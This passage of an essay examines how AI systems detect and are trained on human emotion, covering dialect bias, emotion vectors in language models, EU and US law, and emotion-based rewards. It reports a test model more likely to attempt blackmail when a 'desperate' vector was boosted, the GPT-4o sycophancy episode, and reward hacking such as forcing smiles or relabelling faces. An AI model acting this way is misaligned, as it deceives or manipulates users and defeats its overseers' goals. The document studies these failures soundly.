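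Among tweets that the annotators did not consider angry, SpanEmo, a popular program for detecting emotion in text, labelled 25 per cent of those in general American English and 60 per cent of those in the dialect as angry. GPT-4o-mini, an older OpenAI model, was the most accurate in the study, but its false positive rate for anger was still 2.8 times as high for the dialect as for general American English. It was also four times as likely to miss joy in the dialect.

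Swearing explains part of the difference. The researchers counted as dialect features some swear words and slurs that speakers also use for emphasis or among friends. These words influenced the programs and the annotators who did not speak the dialect more than they influenced the annotators who did. Programs trained mainly on outsiders' labels would learn to treat such words as signs of anger. A version of GPT-4o-mini trained further on community histories and folk tales did only slightly better, with a ratio of 2.6 instead of 2.8.

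The exact rates are uncertain because only one or two people labelled each tweet in the dialect, and the researchers counted SpanEmo as detecting an emotion whenever its score reached 0.05, a low threshold. But GPT-4o-mini had a similar disparity without using that threshold, so the threshold is unlikely to be the main cause. Errors like these could also distort maps of public mood, because SpanEmo found more anger in neighbourhoods where more African Americans live (a correlation of 0.27).

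Dorn and colleagues improved on the usual method by choosing annotators who understood the dialect, but they did not ask the people who wrote the tweets what they felt. A "false positive" in this study is a tweet in which the program reported anger but informed readers saw none. These false positives are a good reason not to trust the program, but a writer could have been angry without any reader noticing.

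### Predicting the average person

Newer models can be very accurate when the task is to predict an average. In *Characterizing Age-Conditioned Affective Reasoning in Vision-Language Models*, Ridoy, Wasi and colleagues (2026) tested 17 vision-language models on 900 photographs. The models rated the valence (pleasantness) and arousal a viewer would feel. Their ratings correlated with those of 822 people at 0.84 to 0.92 for valence and 0.53 to 0.71 for arousal. Unlike most detectors, these models were predicting people's reports of their own feelings, so those reports were the right standard.

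The researchers then told the models to answer as a young, middle-aged or older adult. Sixteen of the 17 gave lower valence ratings on average as an older adult than as a young one. On 54 photographs that people found pleasant despite their sensitive content, the models lowered their ratings by an average of 0.85 points on a seven-point scale. But older people had rated these photographs 0.44 points higher than younger people did.

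Across all the photographs, the models' age differences were almost unrelated to the real ones after the researchers controlled for how pleasant each photograph was. The correlations ranged from −0.03 to 0.09. Even a perfect model could have reached only about 0.6, because the human ratings were uncertain. Only 41 of the participants were 60 or older, which weakens the comparison, but the main results held when the researchers estimated the age differences in other ways.

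A company could test its model against average ratings, get an excellent result, and still be wrong about how a particular group will react. This problem is worse for distress, because the people who react unusually badly are often the ones the company most needs to protect.

### The emotion concepts of language models

Large language models learn mostly from human-written text, so they might acquire people's everyday emotion concepts. *Too Categorical to be Human* (2026) compared the concepts of eight models with those of 72 people in the United States. The researchers wrote 270 everyday scenarios for 15 emotions, with help from GPT-4o. Each participant imagined feeling the named emotion in some of the scenarios, then rated each situation on 17 dimensions of appraisal, such as how pleasant it was and how much effort it required. The models received the same instructions.

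The researchers then trained a simple program to predict the emotion from the ratings alone. Its F1 score was between 0.63 and 0.80 with the models' ratings and 0.26 with the people's, compared with about 0.07 for random guessing among 15 emotions. The models rated different cases of guilt much more alike than people did, and rated guilt as more different from other emotions. Newer and more capable models, such as GPT 5.6 Luna and Gemini 3.7 Flash, had the most uniform categories. Models from different companies also agreed with one another more than groups of people did.

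The difference remained when the researchers allowed for people's ratings being noisier. On average, fewer than four people rated each scenario, and they agreed only modestly. Each participant's way of rating was fairly consistent from one half of their scenarios to the other (a correlation of 0.66), so people were not answering carelessly. But because different people rated different scenarios, this consistency also means that some of the variety in human guilt may come from differences between people rather than differences between one person's experiences.

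Telling the models to answer as people of various nationalities hardly changed the result. Giving them personalities made their categories less sharp, but the personalities with the largest effect also made their answers less like real people's. When the researchers left out the name of the emotion, the models interpreted the scenario as a different emotion 47 per cent of the time, but even when they chose the intended one, their categories were still sharper than people's.

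These findings suggest that if a model treats guilt as having one typical pattern, its advice to the woman who feels guilty about her brother may suit most guilty people but not her. Barrett and Griffiths would both expect human guilt to vary in this way. But the study measured how people appraise imagined situations, so it does not show whether one mechanism or several produce their guilt.

Other researchers have looked for emotion concepts inside the models. A language model represents text as long lists of numbers, and a *vector* is a direction in the space these numbers define. In *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026) at Anthropic studied the company's own model, Claude Sonnet 4.5. They had it write short stories about characters who feel each of 171 emotions, then recorded its internal numbers while it processed the stories.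 For each emotion, they averaged these numbers and subtracted the average for all emotions, which gave one vector per emotion.

The vectors are organised much like people's judgements of emotion words. Their main dimension correlated at 0.81 with human ratings of valence, and the second at 0.66 with ratings of arousal. *Valence-Arousal Subspace in LLMs* (2026) reports correlations of 0.97 and 0.87, but these are with the model's own ratings of emotion words, so they show the model's consistency with itself rather than its agreement with people.

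Sofroniew and colleagues did not find this organisation surprising, and thought that a much simpler analysis of the emotion words might reveal something similar. Hollowell has since confirmed part of this in six versions of Google's Gemma 2 (*The Geometry of Emotion Representations Across Scale, Depth, and Instruction Tuning*, 2026). He made vectors from just the fixed numbers that each model assigns to pieces of words before it processes any context, and these already correlated at about 0.5 with human ratings of valence. The correlation rose to between 0.71 and 0.78 after the models had processed the stories.

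Hollowell also sorted the emotions into ten families. Between seven and eight of an emotion's ten nearest neighbours belonged to its own family, but the boundaries moved when he repeated the sorting from a different random start. His method averages all the stories about guilt into a single vector, so it shows how close guilt is to shame but not how much one case of guilt differs from another. The soft boundaries are therefore compatible with the finding that models have sharp categories.

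Sofroniew and colleagues showed that the vectors affect the model's behavior. For example, strengthening the "desperate" vector made an early version of the model more likely to attempt blackmail in a test. The researchers stress that these results do not mean the model feels anything.

The vectors track whichever emotion is relevant to the current passage, so they are not simple detectors of a user's feelings either. In one experiment, a user wrote that they felt great after taking a painkiller. When the researchers raised the dose from safe to dangerous, the "terrified" vector became more active, although the user still claimed to feel great. The vector was tracking the danger in the situation. The vectors also don't keep a continuous record of how the user or anyone else feels, but the model may still recover that information from earlier parts of the conversation when needed.

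The researchers tried to find a signal for a speaker's lasting emotional state. They trained a classifier on conversations in which speakers hid their emotions or talked about something else, and it identified the emotion at well above chance. But when they applied it to ordinary documents, the passages with the strongest signals had little emotional content. The researchers suspected that the classifier had learned peculiarities of the training conversations. A developer who tested such a classifier only on invented conversations could easily believe that it had found hidden distress.

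This research suggests that language models have learned something close to the emotion categories of ordinary speech, though in a tidier form. It is not evidence that those categories are natural kinds, any more than correct use of the word "jade" shows that jade is one mineral.

### Choosing a theory is an ethical choice

Luke Stark and Jesse Hoey argued in *The Ethics of Emotion in Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2021) that choosing a theory of emotion is an ethical choice. The designers of an emotion-detecting system have to decide what emotions are and which data can stand in for them, and different combinations of these decisions have different consequences for the people the system assesses. Stark and Hoey therefore think it is a mistake to treat computer scientists' models of emotion as the truth about what people feel.

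An employer might use AI to check whether a call-centre worker is angry with customers. If the designers assume that anger has a characteristic sound, the system needs only her voice, but it may penalise her for an accent or a cold. If they use an appraisal theory, the system needs information about what the customer said and what it meant to her. If they accept Barrett's theory, it may also need information about her past and the emotion concepts she has learned. This system might make fewer mistakes, but it would be much more intrusive. The theory also affects whether she can challenge the result, because her own account of her feelings carries more weight if her emotion depends on how she categorises her sensations than if it depends on an automatic response she may not notice.

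Designers should reject theories of emotion that the evidence refutes, such as the idea that every angry person scowls. But the evidence does not settle which of the remaining theories is true, and designers cannot wait until it does. Even if they use the theory with the best evidence, they have to choose which mistakes to risk and who will suffer from them, and they cannot make that choice on scientific evidence alone.

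Tests of AI systems have the same problem. *Why We Need a New Framework for Emotional Intelligence in AI* (Parks, Atluru and colleagues, 2025) argues that many tests of emotional intelligence lack a solid account of what emotion is. The AI company Inflection AI funded the paper. If people construct emotions from learned concepts, a test that uses labels from one culture and short scenes without context may measure the wrong thing. The paper recommends longer conversations, experts in psychology and ethics, and separate scores for skills such as recognising an emotion and responding to it. It also points out that a system could recognise sadness accurately and use that ability to sell things to sad people.

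### When a label changes the feeling

An emotion detector can change what people say they feel. In *On Being Told How We Feel* (2018), Victoria Hollis and colleagues showed people readings of their skin's electrical activity, which rises with sweating. They told some people that the readings measured stress and others that they measured alertness, and this description influenced how people judged their own emotions. In *EmotionCheck* (2016), Jean Costa and colleagues used a wristband that vibrated like a slow pulse. People who believed the vibrations were their own heartbeat reported less anxiety in a stressful situation.

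These experiments don't show whether the participants felt differently or trusted the device more than their own impressions. Kurth's examples are a reason for caution, because nervous speakers who could blame a pill for their unease did not reliably behave differently.

Basic emotion theorists can accept that labels influence reports. In their view, a worker whose screen wrongly labels her as angry may come to believe it, but the belief does not by itself start an anger response. The label is a mistake, though she may become angry about it. If Barrett is right, the label could help to cause the anger by supplying the concept that the worker's brain uses to make sense of an unpleasant, activated feeling.

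This would also make detectors difficult to test. If the company shows staff the system's labels and asks whether they are right, agreement might mean that the system is accurate, that staff defer to it, or that it has changed how they feel. The company would need to ask staff how they feel before showing them the label, and to give some of them false labels or none.

If many people discuss their feelings with AI models that repeatedly label those feelings, their own emotion concepts might become more alike. Barrett thinks people learn these concepts from others, and *Too Categorical to be Human* found that models from different companies share unusually uniform ones. No experiment has yet shown this effect, but researchers could test for it by comparing how finely people distinguish their feelings before and after months of using such a model.

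### The EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act, which entered into force in 2024, regulates emotion detectors. It defines an *emotion recognition system* as one whose purpose is to identify or infer people's emotions or intentions from biometric data about their faces, voices or other physical or behavioural characteristics. Because the definition depends on a system's purpose, it includes inaccurate detectors. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under EU AI Act* explains how lawmakers and the European Commission have interpreted the definition.

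Recital 18, one of the explanatory notes at the start of the Act, lists happiness, sadness, anger, surprise, disgust, embarrassment, excitement, shame, contempt, satisfaction and amusement as examples of emotions. The list is not meant to be complete, and it leaves out fear and guilt. The recital excludes physical states such as pain and fatigue, so a system that detects fatigue in pilots is not an emotion recognition system. It also excludes software that merely registers a smile or a raised voice, unless someone uses it to infer an emotion.

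This boundary is difficult to apply to distress, which can include both pain and sadness. A grimace may come from a sore back or from contempt, and a system meant to detect only pain could easily react to contempt. The Future of Privacy Forum adds that the Act does not distinguish emotions from moods, so it is unclear whether the ban on some emotion detection covers moods.

The Act bans AI systems that infer emotions from biometric data in workplaces and educational institutions, with exceptions for medical and safety purposes. The Commission's guidelines interpret the workplace broadly and include recruitment. They interpret the exceptions narrowly, so an employer cannot use them to justify monitoring staff for stress or burnout. The ban does not cover emotions inferred from written text. An employer that analyses the tone of an employee's voice may therefore break the rule, while one that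 analyses her emails for anger does not, even though Dorn and colleagues found serious errors in detectors that use text. (Other laws, including data protection law, may still apply.)

In recital 44, lawmakers give scientific reasons for the ban. They cite emotion detectors' limited reliability, lack of specificity and limited generalisability, which could lead to discrimination. Barrett and colleagues made similar criticisms of inferring emotions from faces. The same problems apply equally in shops and homes, where the Act does not ban emotion detection. The Act singles out work and education because of the imbalance of power, since employees and students often cannot refuse, and this objection would remain even if detectors were perfectly accurate.

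The ban has applied since February 2025, according to the European Commission's *AI Act* page. Xinhua's *EU to expand enforcement of AI Act from August 2* (2026) reported that enforcement of the Act's prohibitions would begin on 2 August 2026 and be shared between the Commission's AI Office, national authorities and the European Data Protection Supervisor. Emotion recognition outside workplaces and education is classed as high-risk, so it is legal but must meet additional requirements. These were also due to apply from 2 August 2026, but an amending law, the Digital Omnibus, took effect in July 2026 (Lewis Silkin, *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today*, 2026) and postponed them to 2 December 2027. Paul Weiss' *Next Stop on the Digital Omnibus* names emotion recognition among the systems affected.

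In December 2026, the company in the introduction could therefore offer its conversational AI to a woman at home in the EU without breaking the ban, even if the AI used the pulse from her watch to infer fear. From December 2027, that AI would have to meet the high-risk requirements. If it inferred her feelings only from what she typed, it would fall outside the definition, because her words are not biometric data. Her employer could not use the watch to check whether she was anxious at work, even to help her.

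## AI systems trained or told to change how people feel

An emotion detector only estimates how people feel, but developers can use its output as a reward to train an AI system. The system then learns to do whatever makes the detector report a better feeling, even when the detector is wrong.

### Hibbard's proposal and Yudkowsky's objections

In *Super-intelligent Machines* (2001), the computer scientist Bill Hibbard proposed giving machines an "unconditional love for all humans" instead of laws such as Isaac Asimov's. He thought such laws would always be ambiguous, and he worried that a superintelligent machine would look for loopholes in them. Engineers would first build simple machines that learn to recognise happiness and unhappiness in people's faces, voices and body language. They would then build what these machines had learned into more intelligent ones as fixed values, so that human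 happiness rewarded them and unhappiness punished them. Hibbard also wanted the machines to value predicted future happiness and measures of quality of life such as health and wealth.

He foresaw that a machine that maximised average happiness might cause the deaths of unhappy people, since that would raise the average. He therefore took as his model a mother who values each of her children and gives her energy to whichever needs it.

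Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about the risks of advanced AI, suggested that such a machine might fill the galaxy with tiny molecular smiley-faces. In *Magical Categories*, he imagines training it on pictures of smiles, frowns, cats and boats. Years later, when far more powerful, it comes across a smiley-face made of molecules. Two concepts of a smile fit all the training pictures equally well, but only one includes this object. The pictures give no basis for choosing between the concepts, because none of them showed anything similar. Hibbard finds the right answer obvious only because he knows what he wants the machine to do.

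*Reply to AIRisk* (Hibbard, 2006) answers that even simple networks can learn to tell a smiley-face from a human face. Hibbard also thought the scenario contradicted itself, since it required a machine clever enough to control the galaxy but too stupid to make this distinction. But a machine can tell two things apart and still count both as smiles, just as people know the Mona Lisa is paint and still say she is smiling. The example is dated, because today's language models have learned everyday emotion concepts well enough to know that a molecular smiley-face is not a happy person. The general problem remains, because a reward trained on familiar cases can still go wrong in unfamiliar ones.

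Yudkowsky had another objection, which applies even to a machine with a perfect concept of a human smile. While weak, the machine could get smiles only by pleasing people, but once it was strong enough, it could wire their faces into permanent smiles. In a restatement for Edge's *What Do You Think About Machines That Think?* (2015), he added that the engineers would wrongly take the early success as evidence that their method worked. *Debunking Fallacies in the Theory of AI Motivation*, a critic's post, quotes Yudkowsky's term for this sort of outcome, "technical failure", which means that code runs exactly as written but does not do what its authors expected.

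The problem of misclassified smiles is worse if happiness is not a natural kind. Suppose all happiness had a single mechanism, as all gold has atomic number 79. Engineers could then check a machine's concept of happiness against that mechanism, and a molecular smiley-face would fail because it has no brain. If "happiness" instead covers amusement, relief and contentment, each with its own mechanism, no single check is possible, and someone has to decide which of these states the machine should promote. The problem could still arise if happiness had a single mechanism, because a machine trained on photographs might learn what smiles look like but not what causes them.

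Learning what emotion is would not solve the problem of forced smiles. Even if neuroscientists found one brain state behind all happiness, a powerful machine could produce that state with a drug or an electrode, however badly the person's life was going.

Hibbard eventually accepted something close to this. By 2008 he had replaced happiness with "long-term life satisfaction", a better target than a smile. But in *The Error in My 2001 VisFiles Column*, Hibbard (2012) admits that a machine would maximise its reward by changing people so that they were easier to satisfy. He still considered the smiley-face argument mistaken, and now also moot. His admission matters more than that disagreement, because it shows that choosing a better target does not by itself stop a machine from reaching it in a way nobody wanted.

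In 2004 Hibbard also suggested that people's expressions of agreement could correct the machine's idea of happiness. Yudkowsky replied that the machine could then mass-produce things that resembled programmers saying yes. Developers later encountered a milder form of this problem when they trained commercial AI systems on users' approval.

### Rewards from faces

Researchers have trained several much less powerful systems on people's emotional reactions. Jaques, McCleary and colleagues (2018), in *Learning via social awareness*, started with a program that draws cats, crabs and rhinoceroses. They showed 334 of its sketches to 28 people and recorded the viewers' faces by webcam. An existing detector scored expressions such as amusement, contentment, sadness and concentration relative to how each person's face usually looked.

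The program makes each sketch from a list of 128 numbers. The researchers trained one network to predict viewers' expressions from these numbers, and another to alter the numbers so that the first network predicted more amusement and contentment, and less sadness and concentration. They chose these expressions after a pilot study with seven people, in which ratings of the sketches correlated positively with contentment (0.58) and negatively with concentration (−0.58).

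New viewers looked more amused and less sad when they saw the new version's sketches. When they compared sketches from the two versions, they preferred the new version 2,843 times and the original 1,770 times. The new version's cats had larger, smiling faces with whiskers.

Jaques and colleagues thought this approach could help with AI safety, because a system motivated by people's expressed satisfaction would be less likely to act against their interests. That is true only as far as people's expressions reflect their interests, and the experiment shows how they can fail to. Some people smiled at the idea of an AI drawing pictures or at their own faces on the screen, and one beamed at a scribble. Viewers also looked sadder the more sketches they had seen, so the same expression could mean different things early and late in a session. Penalising concentration did no harm in this experiment,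 but an AI tutor trained in the same way could learn to avoid anything that made a pupil think hard. Jaques and colleagues also imagined a home assistant that would learn from an angry tone of voice not to repeat whatever had annoyed its owner, but it might also learn not to mention an unpaid bill.

### Rewards from replies

A chatbot can get a similar signal from what people type. Jaques, Ghandeharioun and colleagues (2019), in *Way Off-Policy Batch Deep Reinforcement Learning of Implicit Human Preferences in Dialog*, collected 14,232 exchanges between people and more than 40 chatbots. They scored each human reply in several ways, including how positive its wording was, its length in words and how often the person typed "ha". They used *reinforcement learning*, in which a program adjusts itself to get more reward, to train new chatbots on the stored conversations.

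Training on reward alone went badly. One chatbot got a reward for asking questions, so it asked one in every turn, made every turn as long as it could, and produced sentences such as "where did you say to me?" The researchers therefore added a penalty for moving away from ordinary language. The chatbot maximised

reward ÷ c − divergence,

where *divergence* measures how far its choices of words had moved from those of the model it started as, and a larger *c* gives the penalty more weight. With this penalty, the chatbots stayed intelligible and became more polite and cheerful.

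Ninety people then rated the chatbots on five seven-point scales. The one trained only on the positivity of replies had the highest total, 15.4 out of 35, and the one trained on laughter scored 13.0. The researchers concluded that emotional signals are especially useful, but the margins of error overlap, and a chatbot trained just to ask questions scored 14.7. Compared with the model before this training, the new chatbots drew more positive reactions but no higher ratings for quality, so people can evidently respond positively to a chatbot they don't rate highly. One version also did best at drawing the reactions that training rewarded, despite having lower quality ratings than another.

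In a follow-up, *Human-centric dialog training via offline reinforcement learning* (2020), Jaques, Shen and colleagues trained a chatbot on 45,179 exchanges, after removing profanity so that the chatbot would not learn it. 80 new users rated it higher than a chatbot trained with a rival method, and replied to it more positively. The researchers still called detecting when a person is satisfied with a conversation an unsolved problem.

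### Rewards from simulated feelings

Collecting real reactions is slow, so in *RLVER*, Wang, Ma and colleagues at Tencent (2025) replaced the human with another language model. They gave this simulated user a personality, a background, a goal for the conversation and a hidden intention. After each reply from the model in training, the simulated user writes its "inner thoughts" and updates an emotion score between 0 and 100. A conversation lasts up to ten turns, and the reward is the final score divided by 100.

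The training used 500 scenarios, such as academic stress and conflicts with other people. The model was told that it was chatting with a friend and that its goal was to improve the friend's mood or bring the two of them closer. One version of the model also had to write out its reasoning before each reply.

This version's average score on a test of emotional support rose from 13.3 to 79.2, close to the 79.9 scored by GPT-4o, a much larger model. The share of conversations that ended with the simulated user at the top of the scale rose from 2 to 42 per cent, and the share that ended below 10 fell from 76 to 9 per cent. Without written reasoning, the model scored 61.7 and tended to use stock phrases such as "I'm here for you".

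Wang and colleagues call the emotion score "verifiable" because the simulated user derives each change by explicit steps. But there was no real person whose feelings could be used to check the score. By default, the same language model played the user in training and in the test, so the trained model may have learned what raises that simulator's score. In casual conversation, which the training did not cover, the trained model's score rose less, from 37.8 to 62.1. However, earlier work found that the simulator's scores agree well with established psychological measures of empathy, which is some reason to expect real people to benefit too.

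Suppose the simulated user is the woman from the introduction, asking whether she treated her brother fairly. The model gets a high reward for a comforting falsehood if her hidden intention is to be reassured, but it may get just as high a reward for honesty if her hidden intention is to hear the truth. Whoever writes the hidden intentions therefore decides which answer the model learns to give.

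### When users' approval is the reward

*Sycophancy* is a model's tendency to flatter people or agree with them instead of telling them the truth. On 25 April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that made it noticeably more sycophantic, and three days later it began withdrawing the update. OpenAI said it had combined several changes that each looked helpful alone, including a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of replies. It thought the changes together had weakened the main reward, which had been limiting sycophancy.

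OpenAI's standard evaluations had looked good before the release, and users in small-scale trials had seemed to like the new version. Some expert testers had said the model felt slightly off, but none of the tests OpenAI used to approve a release specifically measured sycophancy.

OpenAI wrote that, besides complimenting users, the update validated their doubts, fuelled their anger, urged them to act impulsively and reinforced their negative emotions. People can therefore approve of a system that doesn't make them feel better. For example, someone furious with a colleague may give a thumbs-up to a reply that agrees with every accusation and leaves them angrier. A reward based on the positivity of the user's next message might have discouraged that reply, but it would also have discouraged replies that told users unwelcome facts.

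### When developers train for warmth

Companies also train models to sound caring, without measuring how users react. In *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026) tested whether such training also changes what the models say. They rewrote AI replies from real conversations to be warmer, adding empathy and validating language while trying to keep the content the same. They trained five models on the rewritten replies, then asked the original and warm versions questions about general knowledge, common misconceptions, conspiracy theories and medicine.

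The original models were wrong 4 to 35 per cent of the time, depending on the task. Warmth training raised the error rate by 8.6 percentage points on medical questions, 8.4 on misconceptions, 5.4 on conspiracy theories and 4.9 on general knowledge. The researchers also added sentences to the questions saying, for example, that the user was sad or believed a wrong answer. The table shows how many more errors the warm models made than the originals.

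| What the user's message included | Extra errors (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| The question alone | 7.4 |
| Admiration for the model or deference to it | 5.2 |
| Sadness | 11.9 |
| A false belief | 11.0 |
| A false belief and an emotion | 12.1 |

Sadness widened the gap, but anger and happiness did not change it significantly. A developer who assumed that all negative emotions affect a model alike, and so tested only with angry users, would have missed the effect of sadness, which was the largest of any emotion. This finding is about how models react to emotional language and does not depend on whether sadness and anger have different mechanisms in people.

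The researchers ruled out several other explanations. The warm models did about as well as the originals on standard tests of knowledge and mathematics, apart from the smallest model on one test, and they refused harmful requests about as often. Three models trained on the same conversations in a cold, concise style mostly kept their accuracy, and one improved slightly. Warm replies were shorter, but adjusting for length reduced the average effect only from 7.4 to 7.0 points. An earlier version of the study, *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* (Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher, 2025), reported that instructing a model to be warm also tended to increase errors, though less consistently than training did.

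Ibrahim and colleagues suspect that models learn the connection from human writing, in which people who want to be kind often avoid contradicting each other. The experiment used 2024 models and quiz questions with a sentence about feelings attached, so the exact rates may not apply to newer models or to a long conversation with someone who is grieving. The experiment is still strong evidence that developers cannot assume they are changing only a model's tone. The errors were easy to count because the questions had correct answers. The same tendency would be much harder to detect in questions without an answer key, such as whether a woman was unfair to her brother.

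### How companies define distress

Safety rules for AI models mostly do not define distress. OpenAI's October 2025 account of sensitive conversations sorts them into three categories: psychosis, mania and other severe mental health symptoms; suicide and self-harm; and *emotional reliance*, an unhealthy attachment to the AI at the expense of a person's relationships, well-being or obligations.

OpenAI estimated that in a given week, about 0.07 per cent of active ChatGPT users show possible signs of psychosis or mania, 0.15 per cent have conversations with explicit indicators of possible suicidal planning or intent, and 0.15 per cent show signs of heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT. It had about 800 million weekly users at the time, so 0.15 per cent was about 1.2 million people.

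Such low rates make individual cases hard to find. If a detector caught 90 per cent of the users with signs of suicidal planning and wrongly flagged 1 per cent of everyone else, then among 100,000 users it would correctly flag 135 and wrongly flag about 1,000, so roughly one flag in eight would be right. OpenAI warned that its estimates could change considerably as its methods improved.

OpenAI worked with more than 170 clinicians to judge how its models responded. Psychiatrists and psychologists compared over 1,800 replies from different models and found 39 to 52 per cent fewer undesirable replies from the updated GPT-5 than from GPT-4o, depending on the category. When several of them rated the same reply, they agreed 71 to 77 per cent of the time. Two people choosing at random between "acceptable" and "unacceptable" would agree half the time, so the clinicians shared a loose standard. They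 were rating the model's behaviour, so their agreement is little evidence of whether they would have agreed on what the user was feeling.

These categories track danger and behaviour more than types of emotion. A suicidal user may be ashamed, numb or in despair, and in each case the model should take the person seriously and direct them to help, whether or not the three feelings have a common mechanism. But most distress falls outside the categories. The woman who feels guilty about her brother is not psychotic, suicidal or attached to the AI, so nothing that happened to her would appear in these figures.

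In March 2025, OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab published two studies of emotional use of ChatGPT and its effects on users. In one, automated classifiers searched nearly 40 million ChatGPT interactions for emotional cues, such as signs that a user was seeking support or treating the AI as a friend. Most conversations had none, and a small group of heavy users accounted for much of the rest. In the other, nearly 1,000 people used ChatGPT for four weeks. The researchers assigned each person to text or one of two voice styles, and to personal, impersonal or open-ended conversations. They measured participants' loneliness, contact with other people, emotional dependence on the AI and problematic use.

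People who used ChatGPT more each day tended to do worse on all four measures. But participants chose how long to use it, so heavy use may have led to loneliness, or loneliness to heavy use. The assigned conditions are better evidence about causes, and their effects were mixed. For example, participants assigned personal conversations were slightly lonelier but less emotionally dependent than those assigned open-ended ones, a difference that a single score for emotional harm would have hidden.

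### The "affective safety" proposal

*Affective AI Safety* (Ifländer, Plaza-del-Arco and colleagues, June 2026) proposes a broader category, *affective safety*, which covers the risks that exist because people have emotional lives. A system is affectively unsafe if, in normal use, it causes harm by inferring, optimising or influencing people's emotions. Harm includes damage to a person's psychological well-being, emotional autonomy or ability to regulate their emotions, whether or not the person recognises it.

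They describe three types of harm:

- *Affective self-alienation* occurs when long use of a system reshapes a person's emotional responses until they no longer reflect the person's own history and values.
- Fairness and bias harms include persistently misreading the emotions of a social group, whose members may then start to hide what they feel.
- Relational harms include attachment to a system that has nothing at stake, loss of patience with the friction of human relationships, and costs to the user's friends and family.

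The proposal is most useful where it considers effects over time and on other people. Most safety tests examine a single reply, but a person can become dependent over months even if no single reply was wrong. Ifländer and colleagues also cite research in which people who talked to a sycophantic AI became more convinced that they were right and less willing to repair a conflict. If that happened to the woman in the introduction, her brother would be harmed too, although he had never used the system.

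They also criticise the labels emotion detectors usually use for merging frustration with anger and for leaving out whom or what an emotion is about. The second problem may matter more for a safety system, since anger at oneself and anger at a neighbour call for different responses.

Affective harm is a normative kind whose members range from a detector misreading a dialect to political propaganda, so each needs its own test. The definition also gives no rule for choosing when avoiding one harm causes another. For example, an honest answer that leaves a woman feeling guilty for weeks may set back her well-being, while a comforting lie undermines her emotional autonomy.

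### Legal duties to respond

Lawmakers in the United States have mostly regulated how AI systems respond to signs of suicide and self-harm. A New York law, in force since 5 November 2025, requires providers of AI companions to have a protocol for detecting expressions of suicidal thoughts or self-harm and referring the user to crisis services. Providers must also remind users at least every three hours of continuous use that they are not talking to a human. The law defines a companion partly by behavior such as asking unprompted questions about the user's emotions.

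California's companion chatbot law, SB 243, took effect on 1 January 2026. Operators must have a protocol to keep their chatbots from producing content about suicidal thoughts, suicide or self-harm. The protocol must include referring users who express such thoughts to a crisis service. If an operator knows that a user is a minor, the chatbot must suggest a break every three hours. From July 2027, operators must report each year how many crisis referrals they made and use evidence-based methods to measure suicidal thoughts. People harmed by a violation can sue for at least $1,000 per violation.

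Neither law requires a company to identify a user's emotion. A user who jokes about dying might trigger a referral, while a deeply grieving user who never mentions self-harm might not. Lawmakers accept these errors in exchange for a duty that companies can carry out and courts can check.

China's internet regulator took a more ambitious approach in draft rules on humanlike AI services, published for comment in December 2025. The draft would require providers to assess users' emotions and their dependence on the service, and to intervene when they find extreme emotions or addiction. If a user explicitly mentioned suicide or self-harm, a human would have to take over the conversation and try to contact a guardian or emergency contact. After two hours of continuous use, the service would have to remind the user to take a break.

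A provider could follow the rule about explicit mentions of suicide without a theory of emotion, but it would need one to decide what counts as an extreme emotion. It could judge by intensity, which would include a mourner's grief, or by danger to the user, which would include quiet despair but exclude loud anger at a football result. The duty to assess emotions would also push companies to build emotion detectors, whereas the EU's AI Act bans some of them at work and in schools.

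## Ways to define an AI objective about distress

Companies and lawmakers have mostly avoided defining distress. A company's definition would need to work even in situations its designers had not foreseen. The AI safety researcher Stuart Armstrong has studied why definitions tend to fail in such situations.

### When the features of a label separate

Armstrong thinks most descriptive labels stand for features that usually occur together. Happiness, for example, goes with smiling, saying "I am happy" and certain chemicals in the brain. While these features coincide, nobody has to decide which one the word refers to. Suppose an AI gets a reward whenever a customer clicks a button marked "happy", and then learns to recognise smiles. At first, the customers who click are also the ones who smile. Later, some smiling customers leave without clicking, and some bored ones click at random. The AI's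 past rewards fit both clicks and smiles, so they do not show which it should pursue. Armstrong calls this *reward splintering*.

An AI's own actions can also separate the features. In the podcast interview *Concept Extrapolation with Stuart Armstrong*, from AXRP, Armstrong describes a toy system that got its reward from pictures of people. Every smiling face had "happy" written on it, and every unsmiling face had "sad". Once the system could change the writing, it produced unsmiling faces labelled "happy". Armstrong's company, Aligned AI, has published a test in which a program must detect that such features no longer occur together and propose several possible meanings of its reward. Armstrong calls the general task of extending a concept to new situations *concept extrapolation*.

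For some concepts this is easy, since a car in a new colour is still a car. But in Armstrong's account, temperature has two modern successors, a quantity in physics and the sensation of heat or cold. A person with a fever may shiver in a warm room, so a system whose objective is to keep people warm would have to choose between the two.

Armstrong's bundles of features resemble Boyd's property clusters, except that Boyd also requires a mechanism that keeps the properties together. The mechanism makes one property a good sign of the others, but not necessarily a good target. Infections cause fever, so doctors in any hospital can use a thermometer to help find infected patients. Paracetamol lowers the fever without curing the infection. An AI that learned to slow people's pulses might not relieve their distress, even if a single mechanism produced distress. Knowing the mechanism would help designers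 mainly by showing them what the AI should change instead.

Armstrong also points out that splitting a label such as "happiness" matters more in an AI's objective than in a theory. For example, some people with amnesia cannot form new memories. Psychologists who decided that these people were not truly happy would only be changing a classification. But an AI with the objective of making people happy could sacrifice these people's happiness for any other goal if it adopted the same definition.

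### True on every reading

Until designers settle what "distress" means, they need to know what an instruction containing the word requires. Hartry Field's *Theory change and the indeterminacy of reference* (1973) offers a rule for words that partially refer to several things. In his example, Newtonian physicists had one word, "mass", for two quantities that physicists after Einstein distinguished: proper mass, which is the same at any speed, and relativistic mass, which increases with speed. On Field's rule, a sentence containing such a word is true if it is true on every admissible reading, false if false on every one, and otherwise neither. "Jade contains sodium" is therefore neither true nor false, because only one of the two minerals called jade, jadeite, contains sodium.

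Frost-Arnold and Beebe, in *Confused Terms in Ordinary Language*, explain the rule with a story about Fred, who buys an ant colony. He thinks it contains one big ant, which he names Charley, but it contains two. On Field's rule, "Charley is an ant" is true, "Charley weighs over 100 kg" is false, and "Charley is eating" is neither true nor false if only one of the big ants is eating. Other philosophers hold that a name like this refers to nothing. Frost-Arnold and Beebe gave the story to 214 students and found that they generally treated the name as referring to one or both ants. This fits Griffiths's treatment of the word "emotion".

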